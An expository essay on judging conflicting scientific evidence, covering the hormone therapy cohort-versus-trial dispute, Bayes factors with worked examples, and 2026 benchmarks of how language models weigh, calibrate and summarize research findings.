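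The nurses' study could also miss early harm. Grodstein and colleagues took each woman's hormone use from the questionnaire at the start of each two-year period. So a woman who first took hormones after filling in one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next counted as a never-user.

Early harm can even make a drug look protective later, through a process epidemiologists call depletion of susceptibles. Suppose 10,000 women take a hormone and 10,000 do not, and 100 in each group have fragile arteries. In the first year, half of the fragile women on the hormone have a heart attack, compared with a tenth of those not taking it. In the second year the hormone does nothing, so a tenth of the remaining fragile women in each group have one. Everyone else's risk is 0.2% a year in both years. The hormone more than doubles heart attacks in the first year but seems to cut them by 14% in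 the second, because only 50 fragile women remain in the hormone group, compared with 90 in the other. A study that enrolled women at the start of the second year would report a benefit.

*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the nurses' data as a series of trials. Each trial began at one questionnaire with eligible women who were not already on hormones, and compared those who then started estrogen with progestin to those who did not. The main analysis kept women in their original group even if they later stopped or started hormones, as the randomized trial's main analysis did.

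| Risk of heart disease with hormones, relative to without | Nurses, original analysis | Nurses, reanalysed | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Early in treatment | 0.40 (under one year of use, any hormone) | 1.42 (first two years) | 1.81 (first year) |
| Less than 10 years after menopause | – | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Longer after menopause | – | 1.12 | 1.22 (10–19 years), 1.71 (20 or more) |

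The new design moved the overall figure from 0.64 to 0.96, about 60% of the way to the trial's 1.24 on the logarithmic scale. That share is rough because the reanalysis left out women who were already on hormones. The remaining gap is 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Hernán and colleagues conclude that most of it could reflect differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up. The results agree better for the first two years, with a ratio of about 1.5 when the trial's yearly rates are combined and 1.42 among the nurses.

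Later accounts can make the match sound closer than it was. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, write that the reanalysis produced an increased risk similar to the trial's. That is fair for the first two years, although the confidence interval for that period (0.92 to 2.20) is consistent with no effect. The reanalysis showed no increase over the whole follow-up.

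### What remains disputed about the hormone studies

Researchers have not settled how much confounding contributed. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, by Prentice, Langer and colleagues, compared the trial with an observational study that the Women's Health Initiative ran alongside it. According to a summary, *Comparing the Observational and Clinical Trial Arms of the Women's Health Initiative*, the observational relative risks for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% below the trial's after adjustment for age, and still 30% to 38% below after further adjustment for diet, exercise and other known factors. The two came fairly close only when the researchers also allowed for time since starting hormones. Timing therefore explained more of this gap than measured confounders did.

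Researchers also disagree about whether hormones protect the hearts of women who start taking them soon after menopause. If they do, part of the original conflict was a real difference between populations, since the trial's participants were 63 on average. The trial's ratios rose with years since menopause, but the trend was not statistically significant, and Manson and colleagues advised against using it to identify safer patients. The reanalysis of the nurses showed a similar pattern (p = 0.08). *The impact of hormone replacement therapy on cardiovascular health in postmenopausal women*, a 2026 review, also describes a trial in which estrogen slowed the clogging of arteries in women recently past menopause but not in others.

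Results for women who kept taking the drugs are less certain. I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) gives figures from a reanalysis of the trial that compared continuous use with no use. For women within ten years of menopause, the ratio was 1.29 over the first two years and 0.64 over eight. The eight-year interval runs from 0.21 to 1.99, which allows for anything from strong protection to a doubled risk. For women of all ages, the eight-year ratio was 1.69. When Hernán and colleagues adjusted the nurses' data for adherence, they got 0.98 over the whole follow-up. The two intervals overlap widely, but the cohort and trial agree less closely here than in the main analyses.

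Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2015), in *Point*, accept that the cohorts went wrong by starting with current users. They note that the same kind of study agreed with the trials on stroke, blood clots, breast cancer and colon cancer, where the risk did not reverse over time. But they write that it is unclear why long-term users' heart risk fell below that of non-users, and that depletion of susceptibles may not fully explain it.

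Even if timing explained all of the difference between the two original studies' numbers, the conclusions people drew from them would still conflict. Grodstein and colleagues concluded that hormone use appeared to decrease the risk of coronary events, while Manson and colleagues concluded that doctors should not prescribe the combination to prevent heart disease. A woman deciding whether to start treatment needed the second conclusion. Someone who reports that "both studies were right" has to add which question each one answered.

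Other conflicts may not turn out the same way. *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* attributes many long-standing disagreements between cohorts and trials to avoidable design flaws. In *Results of Observational Studies*, Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014) compared 19 associations from the Nurses' Health Study with the results of later trials and found agreement for a quarter or fewer. That count does not separate real conflicts from apparent ones. Doing so would take something like Hernán's reanalysis for each conflict.

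### Twelve laboratories and a copying accident

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests whether language models can work out which findings belong together. It uses an artificial puzzle in which everything else about the evidence stays fixed.

A version with three laboratories explains the logic. Laboratories A, B and C have repeated some of one another's experiments, and each shared experiment has one true direction. A copying accident may have flipped every sign in a laboratory's records, so that increases appear as decreases. If A and B report the same direction on a shared experiment, either both records are flipped or neither is. If they report opposite directions, exactly one is flipped. Let *x* be 0 for an intact record and 1 for a flipped one. The operation XOR, written ⊕, gives 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ.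 Suppose the reports imply:

*x*A ⊕ *x*B = 0  *x*B ⊕ *x*C = 0  *x*A ⊕ *x*C = 1

The first two constraints together make A match C, and the third makes them differ, so no answer satisfies all three. Six of the eight possible answers satisfy two, which is the most any answer can.

The full puzzle has 12 laboratories and 22 shared experiments. The prompt also gives the true state of two laboratories' records, which makes 24 constraints. Of the 4,096 possible answers, one satisfies 23 constraints, another satisfies 22, and the rest satisfy at most 21. Zeevi and colleagues made 48 such puzzles and gave each to the models in five forms.

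In the simplest form, the model receives the constraints directly. In the others, it receives 44 short reports in ordinary scientific prose, two for each experiment, with the pairs unmarked. In one set of reports, 15 to 21 more match the expected biology if the rival answer is right than if the best-supported answer is right.

To remove that preference, Zeevi and colleagues reversed both reports of selected experiments. For example, two laboratories report that virus-like RNA reduced the activity of an immune gene, and after the reversal both report an increase. The laboratories still agree, so the constraint is unchanged even though the biology is different. The last two forms return to the reports that favour the rival. One includes a request to look for a formal representation of the problem. The other includes the same request and a statement that two laboratories independently performed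 each experiment, without revealing the pairs.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol: best-supported answer | GPT-5.6 Sol: rival | Claude Opus 5: best-supported answer | Claude Opus 5: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 43 of 48 (90%) | 3 | 46 of 48 (96%) | 1 |
| Prose, biology favours the rival | 31 (65%) | 15 | 13 (27%) | 34 |
| Prose, no biological preference | 37 (77%) | 9 | 38 (79%) | 1 |
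| Prose favouring the rival, request to formalize | 42 (88%) | 5 | 21 (44%) | 27 |
| The same, plus the sentence on paired experiments | 41 (85%) | 4 | 44 (92%) | 4 |

Both models could solve the underlying problem. Removing the biological expectation raised Claude Opus 5's success from 27% to 79%, and it chose the rival in only one case, down from 34. With the sentence on paired experiments, its success reached 92%, even though the biology still favoured the rival. The gain from that sentence should be measured from 44%, because the request to formalize had already raised success to that level.

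GPT-5.6 Sol changed less, and neither of the two planned comparisons was statistically significant. But with 48 cases, the effect of removing the biology could be anywhere from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 29. Results varied widely among four other models. Claude Sonnet 5 never found the best-supported answer when biology favoured the rival, and chose the rival 42 times. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 27% to 60% without the biological preference, although it solved only 73% of the cases when the constraints were stated directly. Zeevi and colleagues saw larger average effects in the Claude models but caution against generalizing to whole model families.

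### Bias or good judgement?

Choosing the biologically expected answer can be right. Suppose the textbook direction is correct in four experiments out of five, and errors corrupt one comparison in twenty. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the rival's agreement with the textbook on eight more experiments favours it by 4⁸, or about 65,000, to one. Its extra broken constraint counts against it by only 19 to one. A biologist with these beliefs should choose the rival. Zeevi and colleagues say they do not regard closer adherence to the constraints as inherently more scientific.

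Two details of the set-up weaken this defence of the models. The prompts allowed for one inconsistent relation, but the rival requires two, so a model that had matched up the reports and followed the instructions should have rejected it. Also, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the textbook directions while helping to build the task, and nobody validated them. It presumably expects the directions it proposed, so its smaller response is unlikely to come from not knowing them.

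Claude Opus 5's success rate more than doubled with the sentence on paired experiments, which is the best evidence of why it often failed without it. The sentence should have made little difference if the model had already matched up the reports and then judged the biology more credible. The model had probably often failed to match the reports, which left it with few constraints to weigh against the biology. However, Zeevi and colleagues saw only final answers, and the sentence may also have acted as a hint about the kind of answer they wanted.

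The puzzle tests whether a model can recognize comparable findings when they are worded differently. The two reports of each experiment have the same intervention, setting, time point and measurement, and a model errs by failing to see that they match. All the reports describe laboratory biology, so no model had to decide whether an interview and a trial were about the same thing. In the hormone dispute, the risk was instead that different comparisons would be treated as the same one.

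A model given only the abstracts of the hormone papers could easily make that second mistake. The abstracts show that one study compared current users with never-users and that the other assigned women to begin treatment. But Grodstein and colleagues also state in their abstract that short-term users had a lower risk, which seems to rule out early harm. They explain only in the body of the paper that they probably underestimated how long women had been taking hormones, by a year on average, and could say little about the first months. A search system that passes on only abstracts would leave out the detail most needed to judge whether the two findings are comparable.

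## How far a finding should move a conclusion

Once a reader has established that two findings really conflict, they still have to decide how much each one should count. The Bayes factor measures this. It is the probability of getting a finding if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. A factor of 6 means the finding was six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A factor below 1, such as 1/4, counts against the hypothesis, and a factor of 1 should not change anyone's opinion.

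### A worked example

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the hypothesis that a later school start raises exam marks, before seeing the trial or the cohort study. Suppose also that both studies measured marks after one year, so their findings are comparable. The cohort study had a 60% chance of showing clearly higher marks if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so that finding has a Bayes factor of 6. The trial had a 76% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so its null result has a Bayes factor of 0.24/0.95, or about 1/4.

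Bayes' rule multiplies these factors by the odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, so the new odds are:

1 × 6 × 1/4 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 correspond to a probability of 60%. Someone following a strict evidence hierarchy would have accepted the trial's result. Here the hypothesis is slightly more likely than before, because about one in four trials like this one would fail to detect a real gain.

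The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Alan Turing's wartime codebreakers measured it in decibans, or ten times the base-10 logarithm. Weights add, so the cohort study's +7.8 decibans and the trial's −6.0 total +1.8.

The factor of 6 is right only if chance alone could have produced higher marks in the cohort when the hypothesis is false. But the districts that changed their start times may have been richer. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such confounding, and that it would produce the cohort's result with probability 0.6 whether or not later starts help. The result still has probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true, but if the hypothesis is false, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. The cohort's factor falls to 0.6/0.35, or about 1.7, and the final answer falls from 60% to 30%.

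| Chance of confounding | Cohort's Bayes factor | Weight (decibans) | Probability after both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 7.8 | 60% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4.3 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 23% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20% |

An epidemiologist who puts the chance of confounding at 10% and an economist who puts it at 80% could agree on every number in both papers and still end up 50% and 23% confident in the conclusion, respectively. Disputes between fields are often about the chance of confounding, which neither paper is likely to state.

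A bigger cohort would help only up to a point. With millions of pupils, chance would almost never produce a false result, but if the probability of confounding stays at 50%, the factor cannot rise above 0.6/0.3 = 2. Particle physics has a similar ceiling. If there is a one in 100 chance of an unnoticed fault that would perfectly imitate a signal, even a five-sigma result has a factor of at most 100. A physicist who gave faster-than-light neutrinos a one in a million chance before such a result should give them about one in 10,000 afterwards.

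A second cohort study adds little if it has the same weakness as the first. Two studies with a factor of 1.7 each have a joint factor of only 1.9 if the same confounding affects both or neither, rather than the 2.9 obtained by multiplying. Multiplying factors is correct only when the findings are independent given whether the hypothesis is true.

The trial's factor is also open to dispute. If the trial had only a 30% chance of detecting a real gain, its null result would have a factor of 0.7/0.95, or 0.74. Combining that with the cohort's 1.7 gives a 56% probability that the gain is real. A one-year trial's factor would be close to 1 if the gain takes years to appear.

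All the probabilities in this example are invented, and critics can reasonably say that such calculations make guesses look precise. Past results can sometimes improve the guesses. For example, Tai, Grey and Bolland found poor agreement between the Nurses' Health Study and later trials, which might justify assuming a fairly high chance of bias for similar questions. Even with rough numbers, the calculation shows which guess the answer depends on. A GRADE rating such as "low certainty" also includes a judgement about confounding, but does not express it as a number that someone from another field could dispute.

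### Testing the size of a model's updates

Nobody knows the right probability for the school question, so it cannot show whether a language model updates by the right amount. A test needs many questions with known answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) takes such questions from three biological databases. Two contain results of interventions, one on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells and the other on which genes cancer cells need to grow. The third contains observational data on which genetic variants are associated with which human traits.

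In this test, called EDB-Bio, a model receives a hypothesis and up to 16 short summaries of related experiments, then states the probability that one further experiment, which it does not see, supports the hypothesis. One question is whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. In the summarized experiments, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cancer cells and raised it by a similar amount in skin cancer cells. The unseen experiment found an increase.

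Igoe and colleagues scored the answers with a Brier score and a ranking score. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The ranking score is the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher probability than a false one, so guessing gives 50%. Half the hypotheses in the test were true. Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. They also trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, on the task and named the resulting models Ibis0. The table includes the most accurate version, which outputs a probability without writing any text.

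| Forecaster | Brier score, average | Drug effects | Gene needs | Genetic variants | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.307 | 70% |
| Ibis0, most accurate version | 0.177 | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 82% |

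The two leading models ranked hypotheses usefully, but their probabilities were on average worse than always answering 50%. Only Claude Opus 5, on genetic variants, did better than that. The models' probabilities tended to be too low.

This may be partly a fault of the test. Only about 9% of drug measurements and 10% of gene measurements in the raw data are positive, but Igoe and colleagues selected questions so that half had positive results. If a model started from a realistic 10% and was given evidence with a Bayes factor of 9, it would be right to estimate a 50% probability, but the right estimate in the balanced test would be 90%. Low expectations would do less harm on the database of genetic variants, which consists mostly of positive findings, and that is where Claude Opus 5 did well. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, calibration improved modestly but ranking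 got worse.

A second check supports this explanation. Igoe and colleagues rescaled each model's probabilities with a simple formula fitted to known answers, which hardly changes the ranking. Claude Opus 5 then scored 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.206, both well below 0.25. The best Ibis0 model scored 0.171 after the same rescaling, so about 70% of its original lead over Claude Opus 5 came from the scale of the probabilities, and the rest came from telling true hypotheses from false ones more reliably.

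The models also changed their answers too much after a single finding, which the starting point cannot explain. To measure this, Igoe and colleagues revealed the summaries one at a time and recorded how much each one changed the model's log-odds. This change is the weight the model gave to that summary. They then compared hypotheses to which the model had first given similar probabilities. If the weights are right, hypotheses that the model raised by 10 decibans should have ten times the odds of being true as those it left unchanged. They expressed the result as a slope, where 1 means that updates are the right size and 0.5 means that the outcomes justified only half of each update.

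Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3 without reasoning had 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. One version of Ibis0 reached 0.89, close enough to 1 for chance to explain the difference, and the two leading models were in between. The models probably overreacted less than these slopes suggest. A model that writes out its answers gives slightly different probabilities each time, and Igoe and colleagues took only one answer at each step, so some of the apparent updates were noise.

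Large steps do not necessarily add up to a large change. After all 16 summaries, Claude Opus 5 had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans toward the right answer, a factor of 1.4 in the odds, which was less than any other model tested this way. A user might therefore see it overreact to a single study but barely react to a whole set.

EDB-Bio also tests how models combine conflicting results. Igoe and colleagues copied a supporting result and reversed the direction of its effect, keeping the experiment and effect size the same. If a model treats the two results as independent evidence, its response to the pair should equal the sum of its responses to each alone. GPT-5.6 Sol missed that sum by 0.3 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.6, compared with 7.5 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The two leading models also responded almost the same way whether a strong result appeared first or later in the list.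 So they can combine opposite results consistently when the results differ only in direction. The test doesn't cover differences in the risk of bias, such as those between a trial and a cohort study.

### What training improved

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 with proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. If a hypothesis is true with probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected penalty is:

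*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*. Exaggeration and excessive caution both increase the average penalty. Two versions of Ibis0 trained directly on this score, and the most accurate version trained on a logarithmic rule with the same property.

For conflicts between fields, it matters most whether such training helps with kinds of evidence it did not include. Igoe and colleagues trained three more models, each on two of the three databases, and tested each on the remaining one.

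| Database left out of training | Brier score before training | After training on the other two | After training on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Gene needs | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 |

Training on the other databases always helped, but on genetic variants the models still scored worse than if they had always answered 50%. Splitting the Brier score into parts shows that, on a database they had not trained on, the models kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. They had learned roughly how confident to be, but not which findings matter in the new database.

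Even the success with calibration may be specific to this test. Half of the hypotheses in each of the three databases were true, so a model could learn that share from two of them and apply it to the third, a possibility Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. In a field where one hypothesis in ten holds up, a model that did this would assign probabilities that are far too high. If the result generalizes, a model trained on medical trials might assign suitably cautious probabilities to anthropology findings without being able to distinguish a good field study from a poor one.

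### Matching Cochrane's conclusions

EDB-Bio presents evidence as summaries in a fixed format. Published papers are harder to weigh because a model has to find each study's weaknesses in the text. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model reads the studies that the reviewers used, in full where licences allow and otherwise as abstracts, and chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

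The test, MedEvidence, first appeared in May 2025, and the final version covers 25 models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek V3 scored highest at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Medical fine-tuning did not help, and reasoning models were not consistently better than others. The documents mattered, since DeepSeek V3 got only 32% right without them.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lag behind experts. Three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions and averaged 72%. But with only 60 answers, that average has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the clinicians' lead over DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance.

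Models did best where the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst where it was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose. The better models often confused it with "no difference", though the two answers imply very different Bayes factors. When a large, sound trial finds no effect, the Bayes factor for the hypothesis that the treatment works is well below 1, but when a small or flawed trial finds no effect, the factor is near 1 and the reader's belief should barely change.

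One question compares daily Covid testing for pupils with ten days of isolation at home. The only study found similar rates of infection with symptoms, with a ratio of 0.96 and a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. All the models had the full text of the study, and all got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3, for example, answered "no difference". The Cochrane reviewers answered "uncertain effect", because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. The question also covered infections without symptoms, which this result did not include.

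The models were more accurate when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. To improve accuracy, Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt that asked the model to describe each study's design and population and grade it on an evidence hierarchy. The five weakest models improved, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The prompt also made models summarize each article and answer from the summaries, so the drop may be due more to details lost in summarizing than to the hierarchy.

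Including three worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 45% to 63% but lowered DeepSeek V3's to 58%. Part of Llama's gain may have come from learning the answer format. Invalid answers counted as wrong, and Llama was one of eight models that gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time.

Newer models may well do better on these questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on a different set of questions, drawn from Cochrane reviews and clinical guidelines. Accuracy was highest, at 90%, on structured recommendations from the American Heart Association, and lower on reviews and guidelines written as continuous text. The models may have done better on structured recommendations because someone had already weighed the evidence.

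### Do the models lack scepticism?

Polzak and colleagues infer from their results that models, unlike human experts, lack scientific scepticism toward weak findings. Part of their evidence is that accuracy rose with the share of studies that agreed with the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 got 92% right when all the studies agreed with the review and 41% when none did.

The problem is how the researchers measured agreement. They gave DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. When a question has only one study, this is nearly the same task as the test itself, so DeepSeek V3 was bound to score well on the questions it had already answered correctly. When a question has several, low agreement may mean that the studies support a different answer or that DeepSeek V3 misread them. Two clinicians who checked 50 questions each agreed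 with its labels 74% of the time.

Even a perfect label would not measure scepticism, because pooling can produce a result that no single study shows. Another MedEvidence question is whether more people survive when untrained bystanders give continuous chest compressions than when they pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, but the pooled risk ratio was 1.21, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.46. If the trials had been equally large and had each found exactly 1.21, each interval would have run from about 0.88 to 1.67. Combining three equal trials divides the standard error by √3, which moves the lower end above 1. A model that answers "no difference" here has failed to pool the trials, and more scepticism would not have corrected that mistake.

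Some errors went in the opposite direction. Three trials compared closing a small hole in the heart with drug treatment to prevent strokes, and none found a significant benefit in its main analysis. One did find a benefit when its researchers grouped patients by the treatment they actually received. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because of that secondary result, while the review and 16 of 24 models answered "no difference". DeepSeek V3's answer was too sceptical, or its scepticism should have applied to the secondary result instead.

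The answer key also limits how much the test can reward scepticism. If reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer is "lower" even when the evidence is of low certainty, so a model that gave a less definite answer would lose the point. For most of the 329 articles, the models also had only abstracts, which often leave out the details that make reviewers doubt a study.

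Models of that generation chose "uncertain effect" less often than Cochrane reviewers did. This is better evidence, because it does not depend on DeepSeek V3's labels. It is unclear whether the models missed the flaws or detected them and gave them too little weight. Conflict between studies was probably not the main difficulty, since no model reached 60% even on questions with a single study. The reviewers also all worked to Cochrane's standard, so a high score would show that a model can apply one field's rules, but not that it can decide between two sets of rules.

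### When every source is wrong

In *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026), models wrote the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies, without multiple-choice answers to pick from. The test uses 81 meta-analyses published between 2018 and 2025. Three language models scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result, 3.17.

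Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 when it had only the meta-analysis's title and reasoned step by step from memory. Reading the right abstracts raised that to 3.16. The general-purpose model Gemma gained more, from 1.77 to 2.58. A small gain could mean that a model already knew the literature or that it made little use of the abstracts, and the scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

The ranking of models warrants caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash also decided which meta-analyses were suitable for the test, and o4-mini was both a judge and one of the models tested. Human annotators checked the judges on 20 meta-analyses and largely agreed with them, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.81, but they checked only conclusions by Gemma and its medical version.

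In another version of the test, Ha and colleagues reversed the claims in every abstract. All seven models wrote conclusions that followed the reversed abstracts, and their scores fell to about 1. Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability and describe the models as obedient synthesizers that cannot reject misinformation.

But a reader who weighs evidence correctly would usually have followed those abstracts too. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the true conclusion and then reads 11 abstracts, the typical number, that all contradict it. Even if each abstract only halves the odds (a Bayes factor of 1/2), they fall from 9 to 9/2,048, a probability of less than half a percent. Allowing for a 1% chance that somebody had reversed the whole set raises this to about 9%. The reader would be right to keep the original belief only if it was extremely secure, as with smoking and lung cancer,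 or if the abstracts showed signs of tampering, such as numbers that contradicted the text. A fairer test would reverse a few abstracts and leave the rest intact, so that a reader could detect the reversed ones by comparison.

In the laboratory puzzle by Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, Claude Opus 5 often stuck to textbook biology, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the puzzle's reports were mixed, whereas in MedMeta every source agreed and older models only had to summarize them. Neither experiment establishes how strong the models' prior beliefs should have been, so neither can show that the models gave those beliefs too much or too little weight in general.

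### Summaries that claim more than the study

A model can judge a study's result correctly and still apply it to a broader claim than the study tested. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It checked whether the summaries dropped a limit on who or what a claim covered, restated a past-tense result as a general truth in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

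Most models broadened the claims even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people, when the two were compared directly. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten in the study are now old.

Evidence that strongly supports a narrow claim may only weakly support a broader one. A trial in which later starts did not change marks at forty schools after a year may be strong evidence about one year in similar schools, but weak evidence about schools in general over many years. If a model shortens the finding to "later starts do not improve marks", it gives the broad claim the weight that only the narrow one should have. The summary can also create a false conflict. A cohort study that found higher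 marks after three years is compatible with the trial's result but contradicts the summary.

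## Technical style and repeated publication mistaken for strong evidence

Like a summary that drops a study's limits, a technical write-up or repeated publication can make a finding look stronger without improving the evidence. Ten more pages of equations in the school cohort study wouldn't rule out the possibility that richer districts were the ones that chose a later start, and publishing the result in five journals wouldn't add any pupils to the original 30,000.

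### Early tests

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested five models on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each model read two paragraphs from web pages, one arguing for yes and one for no, and was told to answer from that text alone. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model sided with it. The models included GPT-4, Llama 2 and an early Claude, all long since replaced.

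The researchers then had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in technical language either made no difference or lowered it.

Wan and colleagues concluded that models relied too heavily on relevance and largely ignored features that people use to judge credibility. The added line contained no evidence, so it should not have helped. The models' choice to ignore the added references is easier to defend, because adding them did not improve the research behind the paragraph.

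### Impossible statistics in a group chat

Technical presentation mattered a great deal in a later experiment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) ran more than a million trials on six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1. Newer Claude and GPT models have since come out.

In each trial, the model reads a workplace chat in which four sources give figures for the same quantity, and someone asks the model for its best estimate. In one scenario, a senior partner puts a company's customer retention at 85%, a bank puts it at 82% and another company at 80%, but an in-house analyst calculates 49%. Two other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

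Pradhan and Goley wrote the analyst's message in six ways. In a side experiment, they asked each model which source it would rely on most when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. The last column gives the range across the six models, with all three scenarios combined.

| Analyst's message | Example from the retention scenario | Chose the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Bare figure | "My churn model" gives 49% | 7–36% |
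| Suitable method, no statistics | 18 months of data, 2,400 accounts, a correction for testing several customer groups | 62–98% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 46–52% | 78–100% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 48.97–49.03% | 76–100% |
| Out-of-place method, no statistics | Normalization against a baseline group and an adjustment for uneven scatter | 16–64% |
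| Out-of-place method, with statistics | The same, with a measure of fit (R²) of 0.89 | 26–78% |

The interval in the fourth row is impossibly narrow for a sample of 2,400 accounts. It should run from about 47% to 51%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require more than ten million accounts.

In the main experiment, the models gave a number, and Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull on it with a Source Preference Index:

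SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other three. An index of 0 means the estimate equals that average, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure. In the example, *a* is 49 and *c* is 82.3, so an estimate of 59% gives −23.3/−33.3, or 0.70.

When the analyst was alone, describing a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with giving only a figure. Disclosing the sources' conflicts of interest changed it by only 0.056. Adding valid statistics to the description of the method raised the index somewhat further, and adding impossible statistics raised it about 74% as much. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should not have raised it at all.

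When given only the analyst's message and asked to review its statistics, the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But in the chat, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of its written reasoning, and in about two-thirds of those cases it endorsed the analyst anyway. In one case it called the analyst's figure "the most methodologically rigorous despite the suspiciously tight confidence interval". The review results overstate the models' ability to tell good statistics from bad, because all six models also criticized every valid message.

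### How impossible were they?

The 74% figure combines three scenarios, and only the retention scenario has a flaw that is clear from the numbers. In the advertising scenario, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment across 14 regions. Pradhan and Goley call this p-value unreachable because there are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two groups of seven. A permutation test compares the real result with the result under every possible split, so it cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

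But the message does not say that the analyst used a permutation test. It also gives a confidence interval of 3.1 to 5.3 times the money spent, which by an ordinary calculation implies a p-value far below 0.001 against breaking even. The "impossible" p-value fits that interval better than the 0.006 in the valid message. Unsurprisingly, the models rarely named the intended flaw, even on review, where GPT-5.4 did best at 23%.

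In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data, when measurement error should limit it to about 0.75. Only a reader who knows how noisy such measurements are would recognize this as a warning sign.

The models look better when only the retention scenario is considered. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over chats where the analyst had allies and chats where it had none.

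| Analyst's share of influence, retention scenario | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
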